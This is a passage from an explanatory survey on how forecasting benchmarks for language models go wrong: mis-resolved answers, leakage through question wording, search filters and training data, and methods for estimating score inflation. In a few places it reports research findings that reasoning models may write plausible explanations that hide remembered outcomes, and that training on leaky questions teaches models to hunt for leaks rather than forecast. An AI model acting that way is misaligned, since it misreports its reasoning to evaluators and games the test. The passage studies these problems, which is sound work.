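(1 − e)d² + e(1 − d)² = d² + e(1 − 2d)

The extra term is positive when the forecast was on the right side of 50% and negative when it was on the wrong side. With one answer in twenty flipped (e = 0.05), it works out like this:

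| Distance from the truth (d) | Correct Brier score | Average score with 5% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

A forecaster who knows every outcome for certain now scores the same as one whose forecasts are always 10 percentage points off. Forecasts that are confident and wrong receive a slightly smaller penalty.

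Random errors in the answers make underconfidence harder to detect and overconfidence easier. In the earlier example, every event had a 70% chance, and it took about 660 questions to separate a forecaster who said 70% from one who said 60%. With 5% of answers flipped, the events appear to happen only 68% of the time, which moves the apparent rate toward 60% and away from 80%. The better forecaster's advantage over the one who said 60% drops from 0.01 to 0.006 per question, and separating the two takes about 1,900 questions. The advantage over a forecaster who said 80% grows to 0.014, and about 350 questions are enough.

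The audit found two flipped answers in 100. If 2% of answers are flipped, distinguishing 70% from 60% takes about 950 questions, so a set of 1,499 would still be large enough. But the audit doesn't rule out a rate of 5%, and at that rate the set would be too small.

Real resolution errors are probably not random either. A resolver that records a no whenever it finds no report of an event will turn some yeses into noes, but rarely the reverse. If it missed one real yes in ten, events with a 50% chance would appear to happen 45% of the time, and forecasters who lean towards no would score better than they should.

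Flipped answers are also concentrated among the questions that look hardest, because good forecasts score very badly on them. Liptay and colleagues selected 200 questions on which earlier forecasts by Gemini 3 Pro had scored badly or varied a lot, and had Claude Opus 4.6 forecast each one eight times. On 89 of the questions, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%.

They suggest three possible explanations: the model lacked the crucial evidence, the question was too hard for it, or the outcome really was unlikely. The recorded answer could also be wrong. If 2% of the 1,417 answers were flipped, about 28 questions would be affected, and most of them would probably look hard. The filtering should have removed some of these, but nobody has published how many remain. Anyone who studies a model's worst failures on such a set should check the recorded answers first.

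### When similar models write, check, answer and grade

Errors that a forecaster shares with the resolver are worse than random errors, because they can favour one model over another, while random errors affect all forecasters in the same way.

Suppose a forecasting model gives the OFAC question a 10% chance because it rarely reads about new sanctions of that type. The additions happen, so its Brier score should be 0.81. But the resolver also tends to miss such news, so it finds no report and records a no, and the forecast scores 0.01. A rival model that said 50% scores 0.25 either way. If 2% of a test's answers were wrong in this way, the first model would gain 0.016 on the rival in average Brier score. Gemini 3 Pro had the best score on FutureSearch's questions, beating GPT-5 by 0.015, and Gemini 3 Pro agents also resolved those questions.

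This probably doesn't explain Gemini's lead. Every wrong answer would have to match a confident mistake by Gemini, and the two flipped answers in the audit went in opposite directions. Liptay and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 4.6 beat the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro on the filtered set when each model did its own research. So there is no sign that the grading consistently favours Gemini. But outsiders would find it almost impossible to detect a bias of 0.003 or 0.004, and the gaps between models on leaderboards are often about that size.

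There is some direct evidence that agents built on the same model repeat each other's mistakes. The two Gemini resolvers with identical prompts disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the differently prompted one on about 100. Changing the prompt's wording exposed more doubtful answers than a second run did, and a model from another company would probably expose still more. Only Opus annulled any questions, but it received only those on which the Gemini agents had disagreed. Having a second company's model resolve every question, not only the disputed ones, would be a fairly cheap improvement.

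A test may reveal less if the models that write its questions are similar to the models being tested. FutureSearch told its writing agents to look for uncertain outcomes and its quality agent to reject questions whose answers it judged nearly certain. If models are confident and wrong about some subject, this filter will tend to remove the questions that would have shown their error. Keeping the questions with forecasts below 2% or above 98% helped a little, but the earlier instructions had left few of them.

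### Later generators in 2026

Other groups have built question generators since January 2026, but so far they have published less about how often their questions and answers are wrong. *WorldReasoner* (2026) has a language model write questions from clusters of news articles, and an automated module scores them for clarity, measurability, answerability and timing. *FutureSim* (2026) also generates questions from news articles, but asks for a short answer in the forecaster's own words. A program then has to decide whether two differently worded answers match, which adds another step where grading can go wrong.

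Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) describe FABench in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*. They had agents write 292 candidate questions set on 1 July 2026, discarded 31, couldn't resolve seven, and released the other 254 along with 33 from Polymarket. They kept 87% of the agents' questions, while FutureSearch kept 11%.

The reviewer in FABench was a model from the same family as the question writers and had no web search. It could judge whether the wording was clear and whether the question still seemed open, but it couldn't check that a named source existed or published the right figure. A source problem of this kind spoiled two of the 100 questions in FutureSearch's audit. In FABench, seven of the 261 questions that weren't discarded proved impossible to resolve, which is a similar share.

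Wang and colleagues built FABench after many of the events had happened, and they acknowledge that their agents wrote some questions with the outcomes visible. FutureSearch's agents did not have this information. An agent that knows the outcome can choose a subject or a threshold because of it, even unintentionally. For recurring statistics, Wang and colleagues guard against this by setting the threshold with a fixed rule, such as using the last figure published before July, but no such rule can choose which one-off events to ask about.

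Wang and colleagues recorded each answer from the named official source, with a link and a quotation, and had numerical results read twice. This is careful, and official statistics are easier to look up than unreported sanctions. But the researchers give no error rate for their answers, so readers can't tell whether it is below FutureSearch's error rate of 4.9%.

FutureSearch has moved to a larger question set called BTF-3, short for "Bench to the Future". In the summer of 2026 it had 1,907 questions, 392 of which asked for a number instead of a yes or no. FutureSearch's results page now lists 2,386 questions, 371 of them numerical. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, publishes models' BTF-3 scores on its site, although the paper describing the set has not yet appeared.

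The audit of 100 questions from autumn 2025 is therefore the main public evidence on how accurate FutureSearch's pipeline is. It may understate BTF-3's accuracy if newer agents resolve questions better, or overstate it if numerical answers are harder to determine. FutureSearch released the 1,417 older questions with a written explanation and citations for every answer, so outsiders can audit those themselves.

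FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) says that question generation and resolution are now fully automated. The company uses the results to decide which changes to make to its forecasting system. To judge how good that system is, it relies on tournaments run by Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute, because those "leave no room for grading our own work".

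## Tests on past events and the ways answers leak into them

FutureSearch had to wait more than three months between writing its 1,499 questions and scoring the forecasts. A developer who wants to test a change every week can't wait that long. A backtest gives a score the same day. It also lets researchers test a new model on an old set of questions. Wang and colleagues point out that scores from live tests held at different times aren't comparable, because the questions differ.

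The drawback of testing on past events is that the answers already exist. They can reach the forecaster through the wording or choice of the questions, web searches, or the model's training data.

### Daily Oracle and questions made from old news

A news archive supplies both questions and their answers. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025) used one to build Daily Oracle, the question set in *Are LLMs Prescient?*. For each day, their program picks six articles, three at random and three on that day's hot topics. A language model summarises what is new in each article, skipping any that report no new event. For each remaining article, it writes two yes/no questions, one whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no, and two multiple-choice questions, each with three invented wrong options. The article's publication date becomes the resolution date.

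Another model gives each question up to two points on each of seven criteria, including whether the answer was unknowable before the article came out. Questions with at least 13 of the 14 points stay in. The articles from 2020 to 2024 yielded 16,783 yes/no questions and 14,727 multiple-choice ones. One asks whether a committee of the US House of Representatives would vote unanimously in March 2024 to advance a bill that could ban TikTok. (It did.)

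The filter missed some obvious problems. One published example was how many US states the total solar eclipse of April 2024 would cross, which astronomers had worked out long before. Another was who would go on the New York Mets' injured list before a particular game, which revealed that somebody would.

Dai and her co-authors tested eight models without web access, the strongest of them Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4. They mainly found that accuracy was lower on questions from later dates. Between the start of 2020 and the end of 2024, average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on yes/no questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple-choice questions.

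Much of this decline has little to do with forecasting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 81% on yes/no questions from 2020 to 74% on those from 2023, but its training data covered that whole period, running to April 2024. Its recall of recent years seems to have been weaker. Two models from the company Mistral also refused to answer many questions, and Dai and colleagues counted each refusal as an error. Without those two models, the average drop between 2020 and 2024 is 9.5 percentage points instead of 12.

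### Questions that reveal their own answers

Paleka and colleagues call the first type of leak logical leakage. Suppose that in 2021 someone asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A researcher running a backtest in 2025 might include the question because her death in 2022 settled it. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so a forecaster who realises that it is 2025 and that the answer is already known can deduce that it must be "no" without knowing anything about her health.

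The same thing happens to any long-range question that can resolve early. Paleka and colleagues looked at a set of questions that Halawi and colleagues published in 2024, which had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. It could only have resolved so soon if the answer was yes. At least 3.8% of that set had this flaw, and so did at least 10% of a later set called PROPHET.

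When a question asks whether something will happen by a deadline, an early resolution is usually "yes", and forecasters who don't notice this get worse scores. For example, a backtest might draw on 100 questions about whether some event will happen within ten years, each with a 3% chance per year. An honest forecast for each is about 26%. After one year, about three of the questions have resolved, all "yes", and only those three can go into the backtest. The honest forecaster's Brier score on them is 0.54, far worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything.

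The remedy is to use a question only if researchers could have confirmed every possible answer by now. The question about the Queen has met that condition since April 2026. The rule is sound, but it removes many long-range questions, which were already scarce.

Questions written from news articles have a different problem because the writer knows what happened. Paleka and colleagues cite a Daily Oracle question that asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on the 20400 block of Omira Street, Detroit, in early November 2024. Nobody would ask this unless it had happened. A sensible forecaster would say almost 0% and score very badly, while one who had noticed how the questions were made would say yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the set is too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, though they admit this is subjective.

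They also measured how often the answer can be guessed from a question's wording alone. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on Daily Oracle questions and tested it on later ones, without showing it any articles. It got over 80% of yes/no questions right, where guessing would get 50%. (The paper's appendix mentions only the four-option questions, and gives accuracy of up to 80%, where guessing would get 25%.) When Paleka and colleagues regenerated the questions with a newer model and better prompts, DeBERTa still got 55% of the four-option ones right. On yes/no questions written by people, it did only slightly better than chance, scoring 55% on Metaculus and 59% on Manifold.

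For comparison, GPT-4 got 57% of Daily Oracle's yes/no questions from 2024 right. It had far more world knowledge than DeBERTa but hadn't trained on the question set. The shortcuts apparently help a model a great deal if it has trained on the questions, but little otherwise.

Adding altered versions of each question that have the opposite answer helps only partly, because the altered questions are just as oddly specific. A better fix is to start from events that were still pending at the time. Wang and colleagues did this for FABench, the backtest set on 1 July 2026, by having an agent search calendars and news published before that date for upcoming events.

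Questions can also be missing from a set because of how events turned out. If a company closes in early 2025, reporters stop writing about it, so a generator working from later news won't produce a question about its third-quarter revenue, although that question would have been reasonable in 2024. Wang and colleagues describe a more direct case in Hindcast, a set of Polymarket questions that includes only markets where Reddit posts from before the close strongly supported the side that later won. A model that follows the opinion on Reddit will therefore appear to forecast very well on this set.

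### Search results from after the date

Most AI forecasters search the web, so a backtest has to hide everything published after the chosen date. The obvious way to do this is with the search engine's own date filter. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 393 resolved Metaculus questions, with the filter set to the day each question opened. The test collected about 100 pages per question from Google and somewhat fewer from DuckDuckGo.

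With Google, at least one page gave the answer away directly for 41% of the questions, and at least one contained a strong hint or better for 71%. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 55% and 81%. El Lahib and colleagues found four ways in which later information gets past the filter:

| Route | Example |
|---|---|
| Someone updates an old page | A missile database from 2017 that lists launches up to 2023 |
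| A sidebar shows new headlines | A 2016 article next to a snippet about a North Korean missile launch in December 2023 |
| The page gives a wrong date | A page "last updated" in 2020 that mentions Finland joining NATO in 2023 |
| A thorough record leaves the event out | A timeline of US–Iran conflict up to 2025 with no war in it |

These percentages describe what a forecaster could find in a large set of pages, and one that reads only five would encounter fewer leaks. A language model also did the grading, and its scores exactly matched those of human readers on 76% of a sample of 134 pages. But newer tests have also found leaks. *ForecastGym* (2026) reports that searches run after 60 questions had settled revealed the answer for between 43% and 92% of them, depending on the search engine, even with date filters on.

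The leak is worse for older questions. El Lahib and colleagues found later information in 46% of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 and in 27% for questions from 2025, presumably because there has been more time to edit the older pages.

The ranking of search results can hint at what became important later, even if every page with later information is removed. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got results about US politics, including an article on how the Electoral College works. The date had no such association until the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to the time before December 2018 prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology.

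It is hard to say how much this leakage affects forecasts. The closest measurement comes from research on finding data sets. *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System* (2026) compares two search systems on the same historical collection. The one that also carried later information found 2.6 to 5.2 percentage points more of the relevant items in its top 100 results.

### Rebuilding the old web

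The safest replacement for a search engine is an archive of web pages saved at the time. *FutureSim* replays the first three months of 2026 day by day, using 7.36 million news articles from Common Crawl, a project that regularly copies large parts of the web. The agent can search only the articles published up to the simulated date. Because the agent can also run commands on a computer, the developers had to disable web access and block the folders that held later articles.

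An archive prevents leaks through edited pages, but the choice of questions can still leak information. FutureSim's 330 questions come from Al Jazeera articles, so they only cover things that Al Jazeera went on to report. Search rankings can also reflect later events. FutureSearch saved web pages for its 1,417 older questions before the events, but its search tool orders them with today's Google. Wang and colleagues rank FABench's archive with a simple word-matching formula that uses only word counts from before the forecast date.

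The other limit of a news archive is coverage, because it often lacks the company and regulator pages that settle questions about product launches or drug approvals. Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, therefore let the agent use the live web but filter what it retrieves. A language model is given the question, the forecast date and the correct answer. It checks the results of each search and each page the agent opens, and removes anything that gives away the answer or is dated after the forecast date. For a football match between Coventry and Leicester, the filter removed both a headline with the final score and an interview from two days after the forecast date.

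A model can catch leaked answers that a date stamp misses. For example, Yahoo Finance's page of past Apple share prices has had the same address for years, but its table always runs to the present. A filter based on the page's age would let the page through, even though the table contains the answer.

But letting the filter see the answer creates a bias. Chai and colleagues report a case in which it blocked a forecast of award nominations, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast was right. Wrong forecasts don't match the answer, so they pass. An agent that sees the wrong forecasts but misses some of the right ones has worse evidence than a forecaster had at the time, so its score may understate its ability. Leaks that the filter misses tend to raise the score.

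Chai and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.92 between scores in the Time Machine and scores on FutureX, the live test, as evidence that their method works. This result is encouraging, but it comes from 11 runs of only five systems in a single week, and four of the five ran on the same model, GPT-5.4. The correlation could easily be much lower for a more varied group.

Wang and colleagues combine an archive of 20.1 million news pages with a screened live search. The screening model is given neither the question nor the answer, and checks only whether the text was public before the forecast date. It withheld 16% of pages, including those whose timing was unclear. When they reran it on 3,087 pages with more careful reasoning, it flagged later information in 14 (0.5%) that it had first let through. The models' web searches turned up about 130 pages per forecast, so at that rate about six leaking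 pages would get through for every ten forecasts, though few would relate to the question.

The best evidence that leaks didn't drive the results is that the archive alone produced about four-fifths of the improvement that models got from research. The screened web search scored slightly higher than the archive for all eight models. Better coverage or leaks could explain this, but the differences are too small to tell which.

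### What the model already remembers

An archive can't remove what a model learned in training. Researchers usually address this by asking only about events after the training cutoff, the stated end date of the training data. Developers publish these dates to warn users about stale answers, and Paleka and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't treat them as guarantees. A cutoff may describe only the main body of training text, and conversations and ratings that the developer collected later can add traces of newer events.

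One example is a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 with a stated cutoff of October 2023. Asked when President Biden met China's leader Xi Jinping in 2023, it could not identify a meeting. When told that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November, and the summit where the two met. This isn't conclusive, since newspapers had discussed a possible visit in October and the model might have guessed. The software around a model can also leak answers. The standing instructions for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly included the result of the 2024 US election and the January 2025 inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

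Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events after the model's release. Information about events after the release can't be in the model unless someone later changes it or its instructions. But developers now release models sooner after their cutoffs and replace them faster, so few events fall between a model's release and its replacement.

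Wang and colleagues had each model answer without any research as a different check, because most of the models came out after FABench's forecast date. The best Brier score was about 0.20, not far below the 0.25 for always saying 50%. This rules out a model having memorised most of the answers, but the check wouldn't reveal one that knew five or ten of the 287.

### Telling a model to forget

If models could ignore what they know on request, researchers could test them on decades of past events. FutureSearch relied on a mild version of this when it told Gemini 3 Pro that the date was still October 2025. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on nine models and 477 Metaculus questions. About 200 questions had resolved before every model's cutoff, and the rest after all of the cutoffs. The researchers told the models to use only what people knew before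 1 January 2023. If the models had done so, they should have performed about equally well on both groups.

The models did much better on the older questions. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91%, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%. Elections and wars get heavy coverage, which probably makes their outcomes harder to ignore.

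Li and colleagues have good evidence that the newer questions were not simply harder. Early forecasts by people on Metaculus scored almost the same on both groups, 0.232 on the older and 0.243 on the newer. They also compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024. GPT-5.1, whose cutoff was in September, scored 0.204. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of the year, scored 0.136, although it did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on questions that were new to both.

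Reading the models' explanations is not a reliable way to detect leaks. Almost 99% of the explanations from the three models trained to reason at length contained no reference to later events, yet these models' gap between old and new questions was 0.097, compared with 0.067 for the other six. Li and colleagues suspect that such training teaches models to build plausible arguments for answers they already have, but three models are too few to establish this.

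This weakens TimeSPEC, an otherwise clever method from *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026). A model searches the web, makes a forecast and explains it. A second step splits the explanation into single claims and looks up when each became public. If any became public too late, the model searches again and writes a new explanation, which is checked the same way. The final forecast may use only the claims that passed.

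They measure leakage as the share of the reasoning behind a forecast that depends on later information:

Leaked share = Σ|φᵢ|ℓᵢ / Σ|φᵢ|

Here ℓᵢ is 1 if claim i became public after the forecast date and 0 if it didn't. The weight φᵢ, a Shapley value, is how much the claim changes the forecast's score, averaged over every possible order of adding the claims. If an explanation has three claims with weights of 2, 1 and 1, and only the first became public after the forecast date, the leaked share is 50%.

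On 1,942 questions that had resolved before the models' cutoffs, TimeSPEC cut the leaked share from 13.1% with ordinary date-filtered search to 1.8% for Qwen3.5, from 8.9% to 1.0% for Kimi K2.5, and from 4.7% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4. Brier scores got worse by only 0.003 to 0.015, which Zhang and colleagues consider a small loss in exchange for clean forecasts. But scores would also change little if the models still remembered the outcomes and had merely stopped mentioning them, since the check covers only what a model writes down. The method is more convincing for leaks through search. On 827 questions from after the cutoffs, where the models had no outcomes to remember, it reduced the leaked share from 17–19% to 3–4%.

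Xu and colleagues recommend that every backtest list the leaks that remain open. For questions from before a model's cutoff, that list should include the model's memory, regardless of the instructions in the prompt.

### Training on generated questions

Developers also use questions about past events to train forecasting models, rewarding accurate forecasts. Leaked answers inflate test scores, and during training they can teach a model to look for leaks instead of forecasting.

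In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles and kept about 52,000 for a training set called OpenForesight. The questions ask for a short answer, usually a name or a place. Over 40% of the questions that passed the first checks contained the answer in their text, although the instructions forbade it. A second model rewrote or rejected about 90% of these questions, and a program that searched for the exact words of the answer deleted the rest.

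The researchers then trained the same small model, Qwen3-8B, on different versions of the data. Its forecasts got worse after training on 30,000 unfiltered questions, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question. They improved after training on 30,000 questions with the leaks removed, and improved more after training on 10,000 questions that had passed all the filters.

The final model, OpenForecaster-8B, trained only on events up to April 2025, when Qwen3 came out. Chandak and colleagues tested it on 302 questions from May to August 2025, drawn from different news outlets. The model could read only saved news articles published at least one month before each question's resolution date. This gap reduces the chance that it reads the answer, since newspapers sometimes report an event after the answer has already appeared elsewhere. On these questions, OpenForecaster-8B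 had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model about fifteen times its size.

A question can still reveal information about the outcome after the answer's exact words are deleted. One generated question asks who Ukraine's parliament would confirm as the new prime minister by 17 July 2025, which tells a forecaster limited to news from mid-June that Ukraine is about to replace its prime minister. This helps all models about equally, so comparisons between them may still be fair, but their accuracy is probably higher than it would be on questions written in June.

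Paleka and colleagues also note that the answer to one training question can reveal the answer to another. A model trained on the result of an election can infer who won the primaries. Training in date order would prevent this, but the model would then always have seen what happened just before each question, so it would practice only short-range forecasts. Chandak and colleagues tried both date order and random order and saw no notable difference.

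### What a live test removes

Collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist prevents most of these leaks. The question writer can't know what happened, the web has no later pages, and no model has trained on the answer. A test loses this protection if organisers add models late, as happened with Gemini 3 Pro in FutureSearch's exercise, or accept forecasts after the answer comes out. Live tests don't stop a model from copying a prediction market's price or gambling on one big outcome that affects many questions.

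The leak most likely to remain is an event that has already been decided when the forecast is made, as in FutureSearch's question about a US government shutdown. *ForecastGym* gives a rough estimate of how common this is. A language model checked search results saved at the time of the forecasts and judged that they showed the answer to 10% of the 60 questions. Some of these were false alarms, such as an article about an earlier game. Most of the others were cases like a review score that had already passed the question's threshold, where finding the answer takes research but no forecasting.

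## Measuring how much leakage inflates a score

Researchers can rarely remove every leak from a backtest. But if they could measure how much the remaining leaks improved a score, they could correct the score and keep the test. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) try to do this for outcomes that a model memorised in training.

The usual check compares a model's scores on events from before and after its training cutoff. A much better score on the earlier events suggests that the model remembers them. Li and colleagues used this comparison to show that models can't forget on request. Zhang and Stadie found that models can fail the check without having memorised any of the answers, and they proved that passing it doesn't rule out leakage.

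### Failing the check without leakage

They used 1,646 ForecastBench market questions that resolved between July 2024 and July 2026. To partly adjust for difficulty, they calculated how much better the model's Brier score was on each question than that of the crowd forecast recorded before the question resolved.

They tested five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff. If those cutoffs are right, none of the models can have memorised the answers. They then split each model's questions at the median date and compared the two halves, as if the median were the cutoff. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 all did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. MiniMax-M3's gap of 0.017 was not significant.

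The likely cause is how recent the model's knowledge is. A model whose training ended in December 2025 has a good idea of which bills were pending and who led the polls in January 2026. By July much of that is out of date, while the crowd has kept reading the news. Models also know more about the months just before their cutoff than about earlier years. This knowledge is legitimate, but it depends on the same cutoff date as leakage does, so a before-and-after comparison mixes the two.

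MiniMax-M3 probably passed because it had the latest cutoff, so its questions covered the shortest period. When Zhang and Stadie limited all five models to that period, March to July 2026, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant.

They also take this as a sign that the stated cutoffs are accurate, which is less convincing. If GPT-5 had learned some news from early 2025 in later training, its scores from March 2026 onward would still show no sign of leakage, so the experiment can't fully rule out leakage in the first months after a cutoff. But recency is enough to explain the gaps, and the rest of the argument depends only on that being possible.

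### Why more questions don't help

Let m be the model's average Brier score on a given kind of question. Let m₀ be its honest score, the one it would have got using only legitimate information. Let G be the number of days from the cutoff to the question's resolution, which is negative if the question resolved before the cutoff. The inflation is the average difference on those earlier questions:

B = E[m₀ − m | G < 0]

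Zhang and Stadie assume that leakage never makes the average score worse and that it stops at the cutoff. They make no assumption about how honest performance changes over time. Under these conditions, the scores only establish that

0 ≤ B ≤ E[1 − m | G < 0]

A backtest measures m, but nobody can observe the same model without its memories, so m₀ is unknown for questions from before the cutoff. It can't be below m, because leakage doesn't worsen the score, and it can't be above 1, the worst possible Brier score. Every value from m to 1 is consistent with the same forecasts and outcomes. Adding questions makes the estimate of m more precise but doesn't narrow the interval.

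If a model averages 0.15 on the earlier questions, the inflation could be anything from 0 to 0.85. The top of that range is unrealistic, since the model would have to be certain and wrong every time without leakage. If we assume that without leakage it would do no worse than always answering 50%, its score would be at most 0.25 and the inflation at most 0.10. That assumption doesn't come from the data, though, and 0.10 is still more than six times the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 on FutureSearch's questions.

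Part of this result is older. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) describes a 2025 proof by Lopez-Lira and colleagues that nobody can determine a model's forecasting ability from its forecasts once the model has memorised the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie add recency, which explains why the before-and-after comparison doesn't solve the problem.

Similar scores on both sides of a cutoff are therefore weak evidence of a clean test. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested models on 3,000 Polymarket questions and found no sharp effect of memory. For each of four Claude models, scores on the "before" and "after" questions differed by no more than about 0.03. But all four did slightly worse on the older questions, which may have been harder, and that could hide some leakage. The "after" group also started on 30 June 2025, before the cutoffs listed for three of the four models (July 2025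 to January 2026), so those three could have memorised outcomes in both groups.

### How partial leakage pays

A model needn't remember an outcome clearly to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie model partial memory as a pull toward the truth. If the honest forecast is h and the outcome is Y (1 or 0), the actual forecast is

P = (1 − w)h + wY

where w is 0 if the model remembers nothing useful and 1 if it simply gives the answer. The remaining error is P − Y = (1 − w)(h − Y), so the Brier score drops from b = (h − Y)² to (1 − w)²b. The saving is

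b − (1 − w)²b = b(2w − w²)

Suppose the forecast without leakage is 0.3 and the event happens. The Brier score is then 0.7² = 0.49. With w = 0.5, leakage moves the forecast halfway to 1, to 0.65, and the score falls to 0.35² = 0.1225. That is a reduction of 0.3675, three quarters of the 0.49 reduction that perfect memory would produce.

| Pull toward the outcome (w) | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
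| 0.1 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 96% |
| 1 | 100% |

The saving also depends on b, which measures how wrong the honest forecast would have been. If the honest forecast had been 0.9 instead of 0.3, the same half pull would have saved only 0.0075. Leakage therefore inflates a score most when the outcomes were surprising and the training data covered them well. The share of memorised questions isn't a good measure of inflation, because two backtests with the same share can be inflated by very different amounts.

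The formula assumes that leaked information always helps. A model that half remembers a false rumour would move the other way.

### Two ways to estimate it, and a way only to detect it

Researchers can't measure the inflation from scores alone. One option is to also use a reliable cutoff date for the model. Performance without leakage should change gradually as questions get further from the cutoff, whereas memory of outcomes should stop there. A sudden jump in the Brier score at the cutoff measures the leakage just before it. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

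The method measures inflation only near the cutoff. To get the average over the whole backtest, researchers would have to guess how well the model would have done on earlier questions without leakage. The jump in score at the cutoff can also be smaller than the true inflation there. Polls may have made an election result nearly certain before the cutoff, so the model legitimately does well on that question even though the vote came afterward. And some events just before the cutoff may have been reported too late to be in the training data, so the model's scores on those questions aren't inflated by leakage.

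The other option is to use a control model that can't have memorised any of the outcomes, usually because its cutoff is earlier. Suppose the model under test scores 0.14 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones, while the control scores 0.19 and 0.22 on the same two sets. The first model got worse by 0.06 and the control by 0.03, so the difference-in-differences estimate of the inflation is 0.03, and the corrected score is 0.17. The control doesn't have to be as good as the tested model, but its score has to change by as much as the tested model's would without leakage. An old, weak model may have too little information about recent events to show any recency effect, and the estimate then counts the tested model's recency effect as leakage.

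In Li and colleagues' comparison, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat GPT-5.1 by 0.068 on the late-2024 questions that only DeepSeek's training data covered, but did about 0.02 worse on questions that were new to both. The difference between these two results, about 0.09, is an estimate of how much leakage inflated DeepSeek's score. Some of it could instead come from more recent background knowledge, since DeepSeek's training data included that autumn's news and GPT-5.1's didn't.

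Zhang and Stadie also tried a probe in which they ask the model each question in several wordings and average its forecasts. If two events each have an honest forecast of 50% and only one happens, a model with w = 0.5 gives 75% to the one that happens and 25% to the other. Both forecasts should have been further from 50%. This pattern produces a positive covariance between the forecasts and their remaining errors, Cov(P, Y − P), which is zero for honest, well-calibrated forecasts.

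The probe can't measure how large the inflation is. It also can't detect leakage when a model remembers the answers perfectly, because the forecasts then have no errors. Ordinary overconfidence pushes the covariance below zero, so the forecasts must first be recalibrated on clean questions. With real forecasts from Qwen3.5, one recalibration method gave a significant result and another didn't, so the probe failed a stability test that Zhang and Stadie had set in advance.

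A more direct way to detect memory is to ask the model for the outcome. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price had risen or fallen. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, the day after it announced a large government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of 99.99%, and the shares had in fact roughly quadrupled at one point that day. The model's tendency to give an answer fell almost to zero for dates after its training cutoff. Its forecasts from news headlines were also more accurate for the days it appeared to recall. This is good evidence that memory affects the forecasts, but the method doesn't produce a corrected score.

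### Planting leakage in twin models

Nobody knows how much leakage inflates a commercial model's score, so Zhang and Stadie set up an experiment in which they knew the true inflation. They trained two copies of the same Qwen3.5 base model on the same 95 million tokens of ordinary text, mixed with invented documents about 988 forecasting questions. The documents for one model gave the outcomes, while the other model got the same documents with the outcomes removed, so that it learned about the same recent topics without learning the answers. For each question, they included 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies in both models' training data, choosing the number at random.

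The leaked documents had no effect on questions with no copies (−0.003). The inflation rose with each increase in the number of copies, from about 0.01 for one copy to 0.063 for 64. An earlier project called Hubble trained models from scratch on data that included test questions with their answers, and its results show the same pattern. Sixteen copies of a question raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points.

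Zhang and Stadie also used the twins to test the partial-leakage formula. They estimated w from how far the leaked twin's forecasts had moved, then used it to predict the inflation for five groups of questions, from easiest to hardest. With 64 copies, inflation rose from 0.010 in the easiest group to 0.128 in the hardest. Across the 16-copy and 64-copy questions, the prediction fell inside the 95% interval in seven of ten groups. It was too high for the hardest questions, where the model made less use of what it had read.

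They then measured the jump at the planted cutoff as an outsider would, and found 0.052 for the leaked twin and 0.012 for the clean one. A false cutoff 120 days earlier showed no significant jump. So the method detected the leakage at the right date. But the true inflation averaged 0.024 per question, less than half the leaked twin's jump.

Much of the difference came from a side effect. The answer to 83% of the planted questions was no, so the leaked twin learned to lean towards no on every question. This bias did little harm to its scores before the cutoff, where fewer than one in five answers was yes. After the cutoff, more than a third of the answers were yes, and the bias made its scores worse by about 0.028. The jump measures the total effect of the contamination at the cutoff, including damage to later forecasts, so subtracting it from a backtest score could overcorrect.

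The twin experiment shows that the jump can find leakage, but not that it does better than the usual check, the before-and-after gap, when recency is strong. That gap was 0.053 for the leaked twin and 0.001 for the clean one, so the usual check would have worked just as well here.

### What the frontier models showed

Zhang and Stadie looked for a jump at the stated cutoffs of four recent models, using MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 as controls. In a separate test, they compared five models with GPT-5 on questions from before and after July 2025. All five had looked better on the earlier questions.

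| Test | Model | Estimated inflation | Smallest effect it would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
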